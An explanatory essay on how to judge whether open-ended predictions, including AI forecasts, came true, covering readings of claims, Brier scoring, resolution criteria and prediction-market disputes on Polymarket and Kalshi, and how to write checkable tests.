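# Judging whether an open-ended AI prediction or claim came true

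## What has to be decided before a claim can be called true

People and language models make predictions in ordinary sentences, which seldom come with instructions for checking them. Resolution is the official decision on whether such a claim came true. The judge who makes that decision can be a single person, a panel, a body of voters or another language model. Forecasting websites need resolution to score predictions, as do researchers who test how well AI systems predict events.

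Suppose a language model writes in January, "By the end of the year, AI will have replaced the translators at a major publishing house." In September, a large publisher dismisses 36 of its 40 translators. An AI system now drafts every translation, and the remaining four translators correct the drafts before printing. At the end of the year, two judges assess the claim. Ruth calls it true because a machine now does the job that a whole department used to do. Daniel calls it false because four translators still work there and every page goes through them before printing. They agree on the facts, and more detailed staffing records would not settle their disagreement.

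### Meaning, events and fit

Every verdict requires a judge to decide what the claim's words mean, what happened, and whether what happened meets that meaning. Ruth and Daniel agree entirely about the events but disagree about the meaning. Each has adopted a different reading, which is one definite interpretation of a claim's words. Daniel uses the strict reading, the most demanding one that "replaced" reasonably allows, which requires that no translators are left. Ruth uses the charitable reading, the least demanding one, which requires only that the machine does most of the translating.

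Fit can be hard to judge even after the meaning is settled. Suppose Daniel concedes that "replaced" means doing most of the work. The two judges then learn that the four translators rewrite about a third of the sentences, and that those sentences take far longer than the rest. They now agree on the meaning and the facts, but they can still disagree about whether the AI has done most of the work.

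Courts separate the same decisions, because appeal judges re-examine some of them more closely than others. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge*, a 2018 bankruptcy case, the US Supreme Court distinguished the choice of a legal test from the "historical" facts, which Justice Elena Kagan described as "questions of who did what, when or where, how or why". No party challenged those facts, according to SCOTUSblog. The dispute was over whether they met the test for calling a creditor an "insider", and in particular whether a deal had taken place "at arm's length". The justices held that an appeals court should overturn the trial court's answer only for clear error, according to the ruling on FindLaw. Lawyers call the question of whether facts meet a legal test a "mixed question of law and fact". *Not Shaken Not Stirred* (2026), an article in the journal *Judicature*, counts more than 10,000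 court opinions that use this phrase and shows that the phrase is itself ambiguous.

The line between deciding what a claim means and deciding whether the outcome fits it depends on how precisely the claim is worded. If the model had predicted that more than half of the publisher's printed sentences would come unaltered from a machine, a judge could have checked the outcome by counting. Because the model wrote "most of the work", the judge has to use some discretion in deciding whether the outcome fits.

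More evidence can settle a disagreement about events. Payroll records will show how many translators stayed, but not whether the translators were "replaced" if four remain. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrates the difference in *Verbal Disputes* with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. A judge can check for this by asking whether the dispute would end if both sides agreed on what the key word means. Ruth and Daniel's dispute, in its original form, would. Other people could have a factual dispute over the same sentence if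 they agreed on what "replaced" means but disagreed about whether the dismissals took place.

Evidence about language can help, because the rest of the model's answer may show which sense of "replaced" it was using, or the publishing trade may use the word in only one way. Chalmers discusses speakers who mean by a word whatever their community means by it, and when they disagree, one of them can be mistaken. If context and usage permit both readings, further research won't settle which one is right, so the judge has to choose. James could tell his companions to draw the distinction and stop arguing, but a judge has to give a score. Chalmers grants that the verbal question also has to be answered for contracts and promises, where the parties can't otherwise know whether anyone has kept to the terms.

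### Forecasting and resolving

A forecaster states a probability before the event, and a judge states afterwards what happened. On Metaculus, a website where members forecast public events, any member may give a probability, but only administrators may resolve a question. When an event doesn't happen, a judge who records that it did has made a mistake, but a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance has not necessarily made one, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five.

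AI systems now forecast well enough that small errors in judging their predictions matter. ForecastBench is a public test that compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from that group, although the institute had to extrapolate from superforecaster predictions last collected in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots in a direct contest on Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935).

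### Yes/no questions, short answers and loose prose

How much a judge must decide depends on the form of the claim, and a yes/no question leaves the least to decide. Metaculus asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021; the rate fell below 5% before then, so the question resolved No. Such questions are easy to score but can reward bad reasoning, because a guesser has an even chance of being right. They also limit the forecaster to possibilities the question's author has thought of.

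For both reasons, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model on questions with short free-form answers. One question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The answer must be the person's full name, and the source is the parliament's official announcement. The correct answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The judge compares two short texts, which is usually easy but still takes some understanding. "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person, but a program that compares letters would treat them as different.

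A loosely worded forecast leaves nearly everything for the person judging it to decide. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) examined fourteen documents by professional analysts, including two declassified US intelligence estimates. One forecast held that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "backing down". That wording doesn't settle whether a negotiated agreement that each side presents as a success would count. Another forecast gave a cleric a "fair chance" of election, which might mean 20% or 80%. Analysts defended this style to the researchers. They thought a demand for clarity would keep them from saying what "backing down" conveys, which is that a government accepts less than it wanted.

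Lehner and colleagues asked raters who had not seen the forecasts to research what had happened. Based on the raters' answers, 115 of the 237 predicted events were judged true, 72 were judged false, and 50 were left without a verdict. Even when two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed only 79% of the time. One predicted event was that Turkey would "eliminate the safe haven" of a Kurdish group in northern Iraq, and one rater answered yes while the other answered no. They may have found different facts, or they may have had different ideas of what eliminating a safe haven involves. A judge can't tell which from the two answers alone, and needs to know before trying to settle the matter.

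### Resolution criteria, annulment and the reference verdict

Operationalising a loose claim means replacing it with a test that somebody can check. The written rules of the test, including its sources and dates, are called the resolution criteria. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Judges could hardly disagree about a published score, but it covers much less than "collapse" does.

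Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because forecasters who take part accept the method by which the site will score them. If two forecasters read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one will probably receive a bad score through no fault of their own. To avoid this, a judge can declare that the claim cannot be resolved and leave it out of the score. Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for such claims. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" means that the events are clear but the question's meaning is not.

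To measure a judge's accuracy, the measurer compares its resolutions with reference verdicts, which are the resolutions the measurer treats as correct. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system of AI agents that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. They hired an expert forecaster to resolve a random 100 of the questions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each. The system made four errors when judged against the expert's verdicts: two wrong yes/no answers, and two questions that it resolved when it should have annulled them. The expert annulled three questions in all, one because a government shutdown had stopped the collection of data and two because the permitted sources did not publish the figures. These "errors" are disagreements with one careful person, who may also have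 made mistakes.

### The Brier score

Once a claim has a verdict, the usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the model had given its prediction about the translators a probability of 0.8. On Ruth's verdict it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is very good. On Daniel's it scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which is very bad. The forecast and the facts are the same in both cases, but the penalty is sixteen times larger on Daniel's reading.

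The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Squaring the error achieves this. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. With a 30% chance of rain, saying 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21 and saying 0.2 gives 0.22. Brier's figures are twice as large because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

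A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, about 29% of which resolved Yes, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.149. Chandak and colleagues adapted the score to free-form answers and reversed it so that higher is better. An answer given with 0.8 confidence earns 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

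### Reproducible, fair and faithful

A judgment is reproducible if other judges, given the same rules and evidence, reach it too. It is fair if it does not depend on who made the claim or who gains from the verdict. Either property can occur without the other. If a company resolves its own model's predictions under a written rule that doubtful cases count in the model's favour, other judges could apply the rule and get the same results, but those results would be biased. In Lehner and colleagues' study, by contrast, the raters did not know whether an analyst had predicted that an event would happen or that it would not, so they could hardly favour the analyst, yet they still contradicted one another about Turkey.

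A judgment can have both properties and still miss what the claim meant. In July 2006 the betting exchange TradeSports offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile before the end of the month. North Korea launched seven on 4 July. But under the contract's rules, quoted in a letter in National Review's *From a reader*, a missile had to leave North Korean airspace, and the US Department of Defense had to confirm that it did. The department acknowledged the launches but told the exchange it would not comment on airspace, because such details were a matter of national security, so the contract resolved No. Any judge applying those rules would have reached that verdict, whichever side had money on it, but anyone who relied on it to learn whether North Korea had tested a missile would have got the wrong answer.

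Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a question like this misaligned rather than ambiguous, because its wording is clear but does not match what the asker wanted to know. He does not think the exchange was foolish, since a Pentagon statement would normally follow a launch. The loss fell mainly on traders who had bet on the question's evident purpose. People who used the market price as a forecast of a launch still got what they needed.

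Faithfulness to meaning is therefore a third standard, and it can conflict with reproducibility. Gil points out that a trusted arbiter with some discretion could have rescued the contract by following its spirit. But traders must then predict the arbiter as well as the event, and an arbiter with a stake in the outcome has more room to cheat. One compromise is to follow a question's wording when it is clear, and to use the question's purpose to choose between readings when it is not. The missile contract still resolves No under that rule.

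## How wording has led to disputes on forecasting platforms

Traders lost money over the wording of the North Korean missile contract in 2006, and the sums at stake have since grown much larger. On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price works as a forecast, so a price of 26 cents implies a chance of about 26%. Somebody has to resolve each contract, and a trader who is about to lose has a strong incentive to look for another way to interpret the rules.

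Polymarket and Kalshi settle these disputes differently. On Polymarket's main exchange, a participant proposes an outcome and others may challenge it. If a question draws repeated challenges, holders of the UMA cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, decides outcomes itself. Most of the sums below are trading volumes, which count every trade in a contract and so are usually higher than the amounts traders finally won or lost.

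### Words without a clear boundary

In May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. According to the rules reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, the answer would be Yes if a photograph or video showed him "wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025 ET". The rules named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source for the answer but did not define a suit.

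On 24 June Zelensky came to a NATO summit in what 404 Media described as "a tailored jacket and a button up shirt". The BBC, the New York Post and other outlets called the outfit a suit, according to political economist Andrew Hall's essay for a16z crypto, *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that others disagreed because it lacked a traditional matching set or a tie. By Chalmers's test the dispute was verbal, because everybody had seen the same pictures and they disagreed only about what the word "suit" covers.

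The clause about sources could also be read two ways. If press reports decide what counts as a suit, the headlines supported Yes. If they only establish what Zelensky wore, the voters had to define a suit themselves. The purpose of the question supported No. In February a reporter at the White House had asked Zelensky why he wasn't wearing a suit, and he had answered that he would wear one after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* therefore calls the bet on his clothes "essentially a leveraged bet on peace", and in June 2025 there was no peace. But this argument is weakened by Zelensky's use of the Ukrainian word *kostium*, which covers more clothing than the English word "suit" and can also mean a uniform or any coordinated outfit.

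Token holders voted three times on whether the outfit was a suit, and each time about 93% of the voting power went to No. The market resolved No on 8 July after $242 million of trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Yes shares never rose above 20 cents in the final days, apparently because experienced traders expected the voters to decide the same way again, while many who argued for Yes were newcomers. The same guide includes an archive, *All Precedents*, of "implicit rules and guiding precedents" for cases the written criteria leave open. A trader who read only the market's page would not have seen everything the voters were likely to use.

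Defining the word in advance helps, but the definition may itself be unclear in some cases. Before the Super Bowl of February 2026, traders bet on who would perform in the halftime show. Trading reached $47.3 million on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket. During the show, the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the background while Bad Bunny sang. According to the law firm Steptoe, she danced and mouthed the lyrics but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Polymarket resolved Yes, reasoning that her live presence on stage was a performance under its rules.

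Kalshi's rulebook defined "perform" to exclude "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". Under that definition, the answer was No unless Cardi B had sung, and Kalshi could not say whether she had. It used a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities the rules don't address. It froze trading and paid out at the last traded price, 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes.

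Kalshi "essentially gave out refunds", according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), but the payment did not depend on what each trader had paid. Every No contract paid 74 cents, so a trader who had bought at 60 cents gained 14 cents per contract and one who had bought at 90 cents lost 16. One trader who had backed Yes complained to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and asked for about $3,700. The CFTC distanced itself from the dispute and noted that prediction markets have their own rulebooks.

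The same appearance therefore counted as a performance on one exchange and received no yes/no verdict on the other. The exchanges had written different rules, so the two outcomes do not prove that either judged badly. They do matter to anyone who uses such platforms' verdicts to score forecasters. A forecaster who had put the chance at 26% would get a poor Brier score of 0.55 if scored on Polymarket's Yes, but no score if a researcher treated Kalshi's settlement as an annulment.

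Some events happen in stages, and a single word may not specify which stage counts. Polymarket ran a market on whether its own US platform would go "live" before the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the company opened the platform to a small group of testers in November. The platform was live in the sense that people were using it, but it was not open to the public. In the first week of December the question went to a vote of token holders. Polymarket could also affect the answer to its own market by choosing when to let more people in, and a sharper definition of "live" would not have removed that conflict of interest. AI developers often release products first to testers and later to everyone, so a prediction that a model will be "released" by some date can have the same problem.

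Even a question about a single spoken word can be ambiguous. Kalshi took bets on whether the announcer of an American football game in December 2025 would say "turf". After a tackle, the announcer shouted that a player "turfs him", and the odds on Yes jumped from 25%, according to Bloomberg's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026). "Turfs" contains "turf", but here it was a verb with an added ending, so a trader who had bet on the noun could reasonably object that it was a different word.

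### Sources that conflict

Even when a rule names its sources, a judge may be unable to decide the outcome if those sources contradict each other. Traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. According to a16z crypto, "official information" pointed to Maduro, but a "consensus of credible reporting" pointed to the opposition. Traders later complained of theft and rigging.

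If the question's author had ranked the two sources beforehand, the judge would have known which to follow, and the author would have had to decide what "win" meant. The official declaration, even a fraudulent one, is the right source for someone who wants to know who will govern Venezuela, because the declared winner holds the power, while the independent reports are the right source for someone who wants to know how Venezuelans voted. Both questions have the same answer in most elections, so an author can fail to notice that they need to choose between them.

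Naming a single source removes the conflict between sources but gives great influence to whoever controls the one chosen. Hall's essay mentions a contract on territory in Ukraine that was to resolve according to a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. The map was presumably a sensible choice before people bet on it, but a source that suits an unpaid forecasting tournament may not suit a market, where traders can profit from corrupting it.

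Polymarket tried to rely on one source more carefully in a market disputed in December 2026, which asked whether bitcoins would move out of wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor. Nobody can check directly which wallets are Satoshi's, so the rules use the labels of Arkham, a company that identifies the owners of cryptocurrency wallets. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026), a transaction does not count if Arkham withdraws the Satoshi label or names another owner. If Arkham shuts down permanently, the rules use a consensus of credible sources instead.

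These rules cover what happens if the source changes its opinion or disappears, which authors often forget to address. Even so, participants twice proposed Yes, others twice challenged them, and the market went to final review. It was still unsettled on 6 December. The rules also changed the question, because the outcome depends partly on Arkham's records as well as on what bitcoin's inventor does. The contract would resolve No if Satoshi spent coins from a wallet that Arkham had never labelled, and a stranger whose wallet Arkham had wrongly labelled as Satoshi's could make it resolve Yes.

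### The date of an event and the date of the news

The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, owns more than 800,000 bitcoins and had a reputation for never selling them. Polymarket offered a series of contracts on whether it would sell any by a given date. Galaxy (2026), a cryptocurrency investment firm that held Yes shares in the market, reports the rules in its analysis. A contract would resolve Yes if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline. The main source would be "information from MSTR and onchain data", meaning the company's statements and the public record of cryptocurrency transactions.

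On 1 June 2026, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The contract with a 31 May deadline was still trading, and its Yes price jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought roughly 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents, believing the profit was guaranteed. At 1 p.m., Polymarket added a note to the market page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The Yes price fell below 1 cent within seconds.

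Participants proposed No twice, and others challenged it both times. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported No in the final vote. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) puts the trading volume at more than $60 million, while Galaxy puts it at $301 million, perhaps because Galaxy counted several deadlines in the series together.

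Both sides agreed that Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. The Yes side held that the sale only had to happen by the deadline, while the No side held that the public also had to be able to confirm it by then. Galaxy calls the note a retroactive change of rules. Galaxy's stake in the outcome is a reason for caution, but the original wording supports its view. The rule used the verb "sells", and the clause about sources specified where a judge should look but set no date by which the evidence had to exist. Galaxy concedes that the No side has a good-faith argument that a market can't resolve on information that did not exist at its cutoff. That argument would be stronger if the market had already closed, but the filing arrived before anyone had settled the contract, so a judge could have read it.

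Polymarket's rules for the suit market the year before required that the images "be taken and released within this market's timeframe". The No side wanted to read the same condition into the Strategy contract. Because Polymarket had published such a clause before, its omission here is harder to excuse, and traders could fairly infer that the Strategy contract had no such requirement.

The Strategy contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved Yes without a dispute. Both sides could accept this because the sale and its disclosure had happened before those deadlines. The two readings led to different answers only if the deadline fell between the sale and the disclosure.

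The end of the US government shutdown in November 2025 led to a similar complaint, although the rule was clear. A contract on the end date was to be resolved using the website of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update its website until the 13th. Traders who correctly picked the 12th lost, Hall writes, "to a website admin's delay". In Gil's terms, the question was misaligned rather than ambiguous, like the missile contract.

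Researchers who study these markets also have to choose a date for each event. A market resolves some time after its event, with a delay that depends on the procedure for proposals and challenges. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), an analysis of Polymarket prices, therefore uses the date of the first web report that meets the market's rule. By that method, Strategy's sale would be dated 1 June, when the filing made it public. This suits a study of prices, since most traders cannot react to an event before it is public, but it does not mean that a person who predicted a sale in May was wrong.

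The same gap between an event and its announcement arises with claims about AI whenever a company delays announcing a result. If a laboratory's system proves a theorem in December and the laboratory publishes the proof in January, a prediction that the system would do so "by the end of the year" is true only if the question goes by the date of the proof rather than the date of publication.

### Conditions met only in part

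In 2026 Polymarket ran several contracts, each with its own deadline, on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal". A qualifying agreement had to state explicitly that the fighting was over or would "permanently cease", or give some other clear sign that the peace would last, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Temporary agreements did not count.

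In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding that both sides of the bet could cite. It declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations". It also committed the parties to negotiate and "reach a final agreement within 60 days", according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*. Traders who had bet on Yes relied on the word "permanent". Their opponents replied that a text promising a later final agreement can't itself be final. They also noted that parts of the arrangement were openly temporary, including a 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Chepkova's *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* (2026). The memorandum left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions against it for further talks.

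According to Ynetnews, the contract with a deadline of 15 June required either an official signing or public announcements by both governments that they had signed. Donald Trump signed at a ceremony on 17 June, two days late, so a Yes resolution depended on the announcements. Trump had written on 14 June that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum. Neither "complete" nor "finalised" necessarily means "signed". Losing traders argued that the US government had made no official statement of a signing, and that Iran had gone back on its statement before the deadline.

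The market resolved Yes. While the vote was still open, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes. Trading totaled $177 million in the 15 June contract and $479 million across all the deadlines. A group of traders who had lost money then threatened legal action. One of them calculated that seven of the 565 voters held just over half of the voting power and all seven voted Yes.

The verdict on permanence is defensible because the rule was about what the agreement stated, and the agreement did state a permanent end to military operations. Critics have pointed to Trump's remark on 17 June that if he disliked the memorandum "we'll go back to shooting at them", and Ynetnews points to attacks that continued afterwards. Neither shows that the text failed to meet the rule, since governments break agreements that they have called permanent. Those facts would matter much more if the question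 were whether the war was over. The verdict on timing looks weaker because it depends on counting Trump's post as a government announcement of a signing that he had not yet carried out.

Polymarket had faced the problem of a half-finished deal before. Craig, a reporter for DL News, recalls a $7 million market in March 2025 on a mineral agreement between Ukraine and the United States, which resolved Yes although the two governments had made no official agreement. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports that contracts on a US–Iran ceasefire drew more than $170 million in April 2026 and raised doubts about whether the platform could settle them cleanly. Diplomacy tends to produce announcements, frameworks and interim terms well before a treaty, so a yes/no question about "a deal" has to set which stage counts as one.

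### Results that no listed answer fits

A question can be clearly worded but omit a possible result. At the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. Polymarket's framework for the event allowed only one answer to be true, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of the exchange. A judge had no correct option, because choosing either player would record that the other had not won.

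Steptoe gives an older example from American football, where Peyton Manning and Steve McNair shared the 2003 award for most valuable player. Someone writing a question about that award today can look up the precedent and say what happens in a tie. Other surprises have no precedent, so the best available protection is a general clause, such as an equal split among the winners or an annulment. Such a clause settles the payments but does not make any of the listed answers right.

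### How often disputes happen

Wen and colleagues collected every market that Polymarket's public data service listed in October 2025. Of these 140,582 markets, 558 (about 0.4%) had at least one disputed proposal. Sport made up 31.5% of the disputed markets, politics 20.4% and cryptocurrency 16.7%.

UMA, the project behind the voting system, has published a dispute rate five times as high, at 2% of proposed outcomes. A later post, *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), gives a rate of about 1.3%. The rates differ partly because Wen and colleagues divided by all listed markets, including open ones on which nobody may yet have proposed an outcome, while UMA divided by proposals. UMA's system also serves customers other than Polymarket.

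More than 80% of the disputes that UMA counts have little to do with the meaning of words, because they concern proposals that somebody made before the event had finished. That leaves about 0.4% of all proposals with a dispute over substance. This figure matches the rate from Wen and colleagues only by coincidence, because their 558 include early proposals too. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* lists a typical example of an early proposal, in a market on the winning margin in a World Cup match. The market had a volume of $132, and 100% of the votes were for "Too Early".

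UMA also infers from the 0.4% that voters "converge on the same answer" in 99.6% of the cases that reach a vote, but its numbers don't support this. The 99.6% consists almost entirely of proposals that nobody disputed or that somebody made too early, so it doesn't measure how often voters agree on the hard cases.

Inexperienced users caused many of the avoidable disputes. Over three months in 2025, users with a good record of proposing outcomes were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. In August 2025, Polymarket began accepting proposals only from users with such a record. This kind of change can lower the dispute rate even if the wording of questions stays the same, so a lower rate is weak evidence that the wording has improved.

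By early June 2026 Polymarket had logged more than 1,150 disputed markets for the year, already more than in all of 2025, according to The Defiant. The exchange has also grown. About 230 contracts entered the dispute process in April 2026, less than 1% of Polymarket's contracts, according to a Bloomberg analysis relayed by Coinlive. The number of disputes reflects the judges' workload, but it is little evidence of how good the questions are unless it is compared with the total number of markets.

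Bloomberg found that disputes also become more frequent as a contract's volume rises. A rough comparison of published totals fits this. The disputed markets that Wen and colleagues identified had a volume of $972 million, while ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports $54.4 billion wagered on all markets settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Disputed markets therefore account for about 1.8% of the money, more than four times their share of the number of markets, though the two totals cover different periods. Large markets may have harder questions, but they also give losing bettors more reason to pay the deposit that a challenge requires, whereas a badly worded question with $132 bet on it can go unchallenged.

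Even the higher rates are probably too optimistic for loose predictions about AI. Question writers on these platforms set rules before the event and can avoid subjects that are hard to reduce to a yes/no answer. The raters in Lehner and colleagues' study had no such rules, and they often contradicted each other. Some questions on the platforms are about AI. UMA gives "Which company has the best AI model by the end of August?" as an example of a more complex request.

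### Which rules would have prevented the disputes

In most of these cases, the missing rule looks more obvious in hindsight than it did beforehand. Wen and colleagues found that language models could barely predict from the text of the rules which markets would end in a dispute. The last column of the table shows whether an author could reasonably have seen the need for the rule when writing the question. "No" means that no foreseeable rule would have prevented the problem.

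| Fault | Case | Rule that would have prevented the dispute | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear boundary of a word | Zelensky's suit | Yes if a majority of five named news outlets call the outfit a suit | Yes |
| Unclear boundary inside a definition | Cardi B at the Super Bowl | Yes only if the broadcast carries the artist's own voice or instrument | Yes |
| Event that happens in stages | Polymarket's US platform | Yes once any adult US resident can open an account and trade | Yes |
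| Different forms of a word | "Turf" and "turfs" | A list of the forms that count | Yes |
| Conflicting sources | Venezuela's election | The electoral authority's declaration decides, even if others allege fraud | Yes |
| Source that a trader can alter | Map of Ukraine | Two independent sources must agree, and edits made near the deadline do not count | Partly: errors were foreseeable, this particular edit less so |
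| Event date or confirmation date | Strategy's bitcoin sale | The sale must happen by the deadline, and evidence counts if it appears within the next 30 days | Yes |
| Source that lags behind the event | End of the US shutdown | The date on which the president signs the funding bill decides | Yes |
| Condition met only in part | US–Iran peace deal | A deal that leaves a final agreement to later talks does not count, and both governments must have signed by the deadline | Partly: interim deals are common, but this text called itself permanent as well |
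| Result missing from the list of answers | Shared World Blitz title | None that would make a single listed winner correct; a clause for shared titles could only divide the payment | No |

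## Writing the test before the outcome is known

Most of the rules missing from those disputes were foreseeable, but a rule is only useful if somebody writes it before the event. Suppose that in December 2026 a language model predicts that "European regulators will take serious action against a major AI developer next year." By the end of 2027, the European Commission has opened an investigation into a large developer but has not fined it. People who already know this outcome can decide that an investigation counts as serious if they want the model to be right, or that only a fine does if they want it to be wrong.

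*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes other ways to avoid admitting a mistake. A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can argue that the event almost happened, or that it will still happen later. Forecasters can also protect themselves with vague words such as "might happen". A written test with a deadline rules out most of these excuses. If the Commission nearly imposes a fine in 2027, or imposes one in January 2028, the prediction of a fine in 2027 is false.

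### The clairvoyance test

A claim's author can check whether it needs more work by imagining handing it to a clairvoyant. The decision analyst Ronald Howard called this the clarity test and discussed it in *Decision Analysis* (1988). His clairvoyant knows every future event and measurement but, as he later specified, has no judgment. A claim passes if the clairvoyant can say whether it came true without asking what it means.

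The prediction about regulators fails the test. The clairvoyant would know about every letter, inspection and fine of 2027, but would still have to ask which regulators are European, which developers are major and which actions are serious. A sensible person would guess that a reminder about late paperwork is not serious action, but the clairvoyant has no judgment and would need a rule to exclude it.

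Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to apply this check, which the guidelines credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. One example they give of a question that has difficulty passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even complete records of everything an AI system did would not settle this, because the question doesn't define "goal" or explain how to tell a supplied goal from a new one.

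A claim can pass the clairvoyance test and still be impossible to judge. A clairvoyant would know whether bitcoin's inventor had moved any coins, but an ordinary judge needs a source that can establish it. A clear test can also miss what people wanted to know, as the one in the North Korean missile contract did. The test's author therefore has to define the words, find a source, and compare the finished test with the original claim.

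### From a sentence to a test

The test's author should first record the claim in its original words, with its date and the surrounding text. For example, "next year" means 2027 if the model wrote it in December 2026. Language models can be wrong about the current date, so the author should check whether the rest of the answer shows that the model had a different year in mind. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires absolute dates because people may read a question years later, when a phrase such as "in the next 100 years" is hard to interpret.

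The next step is to split compound claims, if the author can ask the model for a separate probability for each part. If the model had added "and American regulators will follow", the sentence would contain two predictions, and one could come true without the other. Separate tests would be more informative, but a probability for the whole sentence does not apply to each part. If the model gives a 60% chance that both events will happen, it must give each one at least 60%, and it might give one of them 90%. Without separate probabilities, it is better to keep the sentence whole and call it true only if both parts are.

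The original sentence is a single prediction with several conditions, and one event has to meet all of them. A heavy fine for a small start-up and a warning letter to a large company do not together count as serious action against a major developer.

"European regulators" could mean the institutions of the European Union, the national authorities of its members, or regulators anywhere in Europe, including Britain. Most people would accept the sentence as true if only one regulator acted, although the plural might suggest that at least two must. The author decides to count the European Commission and any public authority of an EU member state. For "major AI developer", the author lists Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, together with their parent companies and subsidiaries. Somebody may object that Microsoft is missing, but they can see the list before the year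 begins. A list suits a one-year prediction, but a rule based on size would be better for a twenty-year one, because some of these companies may no longer exist by then.

Words such as "most", "routinely" and "serious" describe a degree, so whoever writes the test has to choose a cutoff. Gil describes a bet made in 2016 that depended on whether a restaurant "regularly sells" a dish made of cultured meat for under $100. When the bet came due at the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to work out a test. A cutoff of "at least 50 days in 2021" would have been arbitrary, but the bettors could have checked it.

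The cutoff should also be observable. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* recommends this for questions put to scientific experts, and also recommends specifying the region, period and units. A judge can observe a fine but not how worried a company's managers are. The author defines a serious action as a fine of at least €10 million or an order to withdraw, suspend or change an AI product. "At least" means that a fine of exactly €10 million counts. Since some EU countries do not use the euro, the author adds that the judge will convert other currencies at the European Central Bank's rate on the day of the decision.

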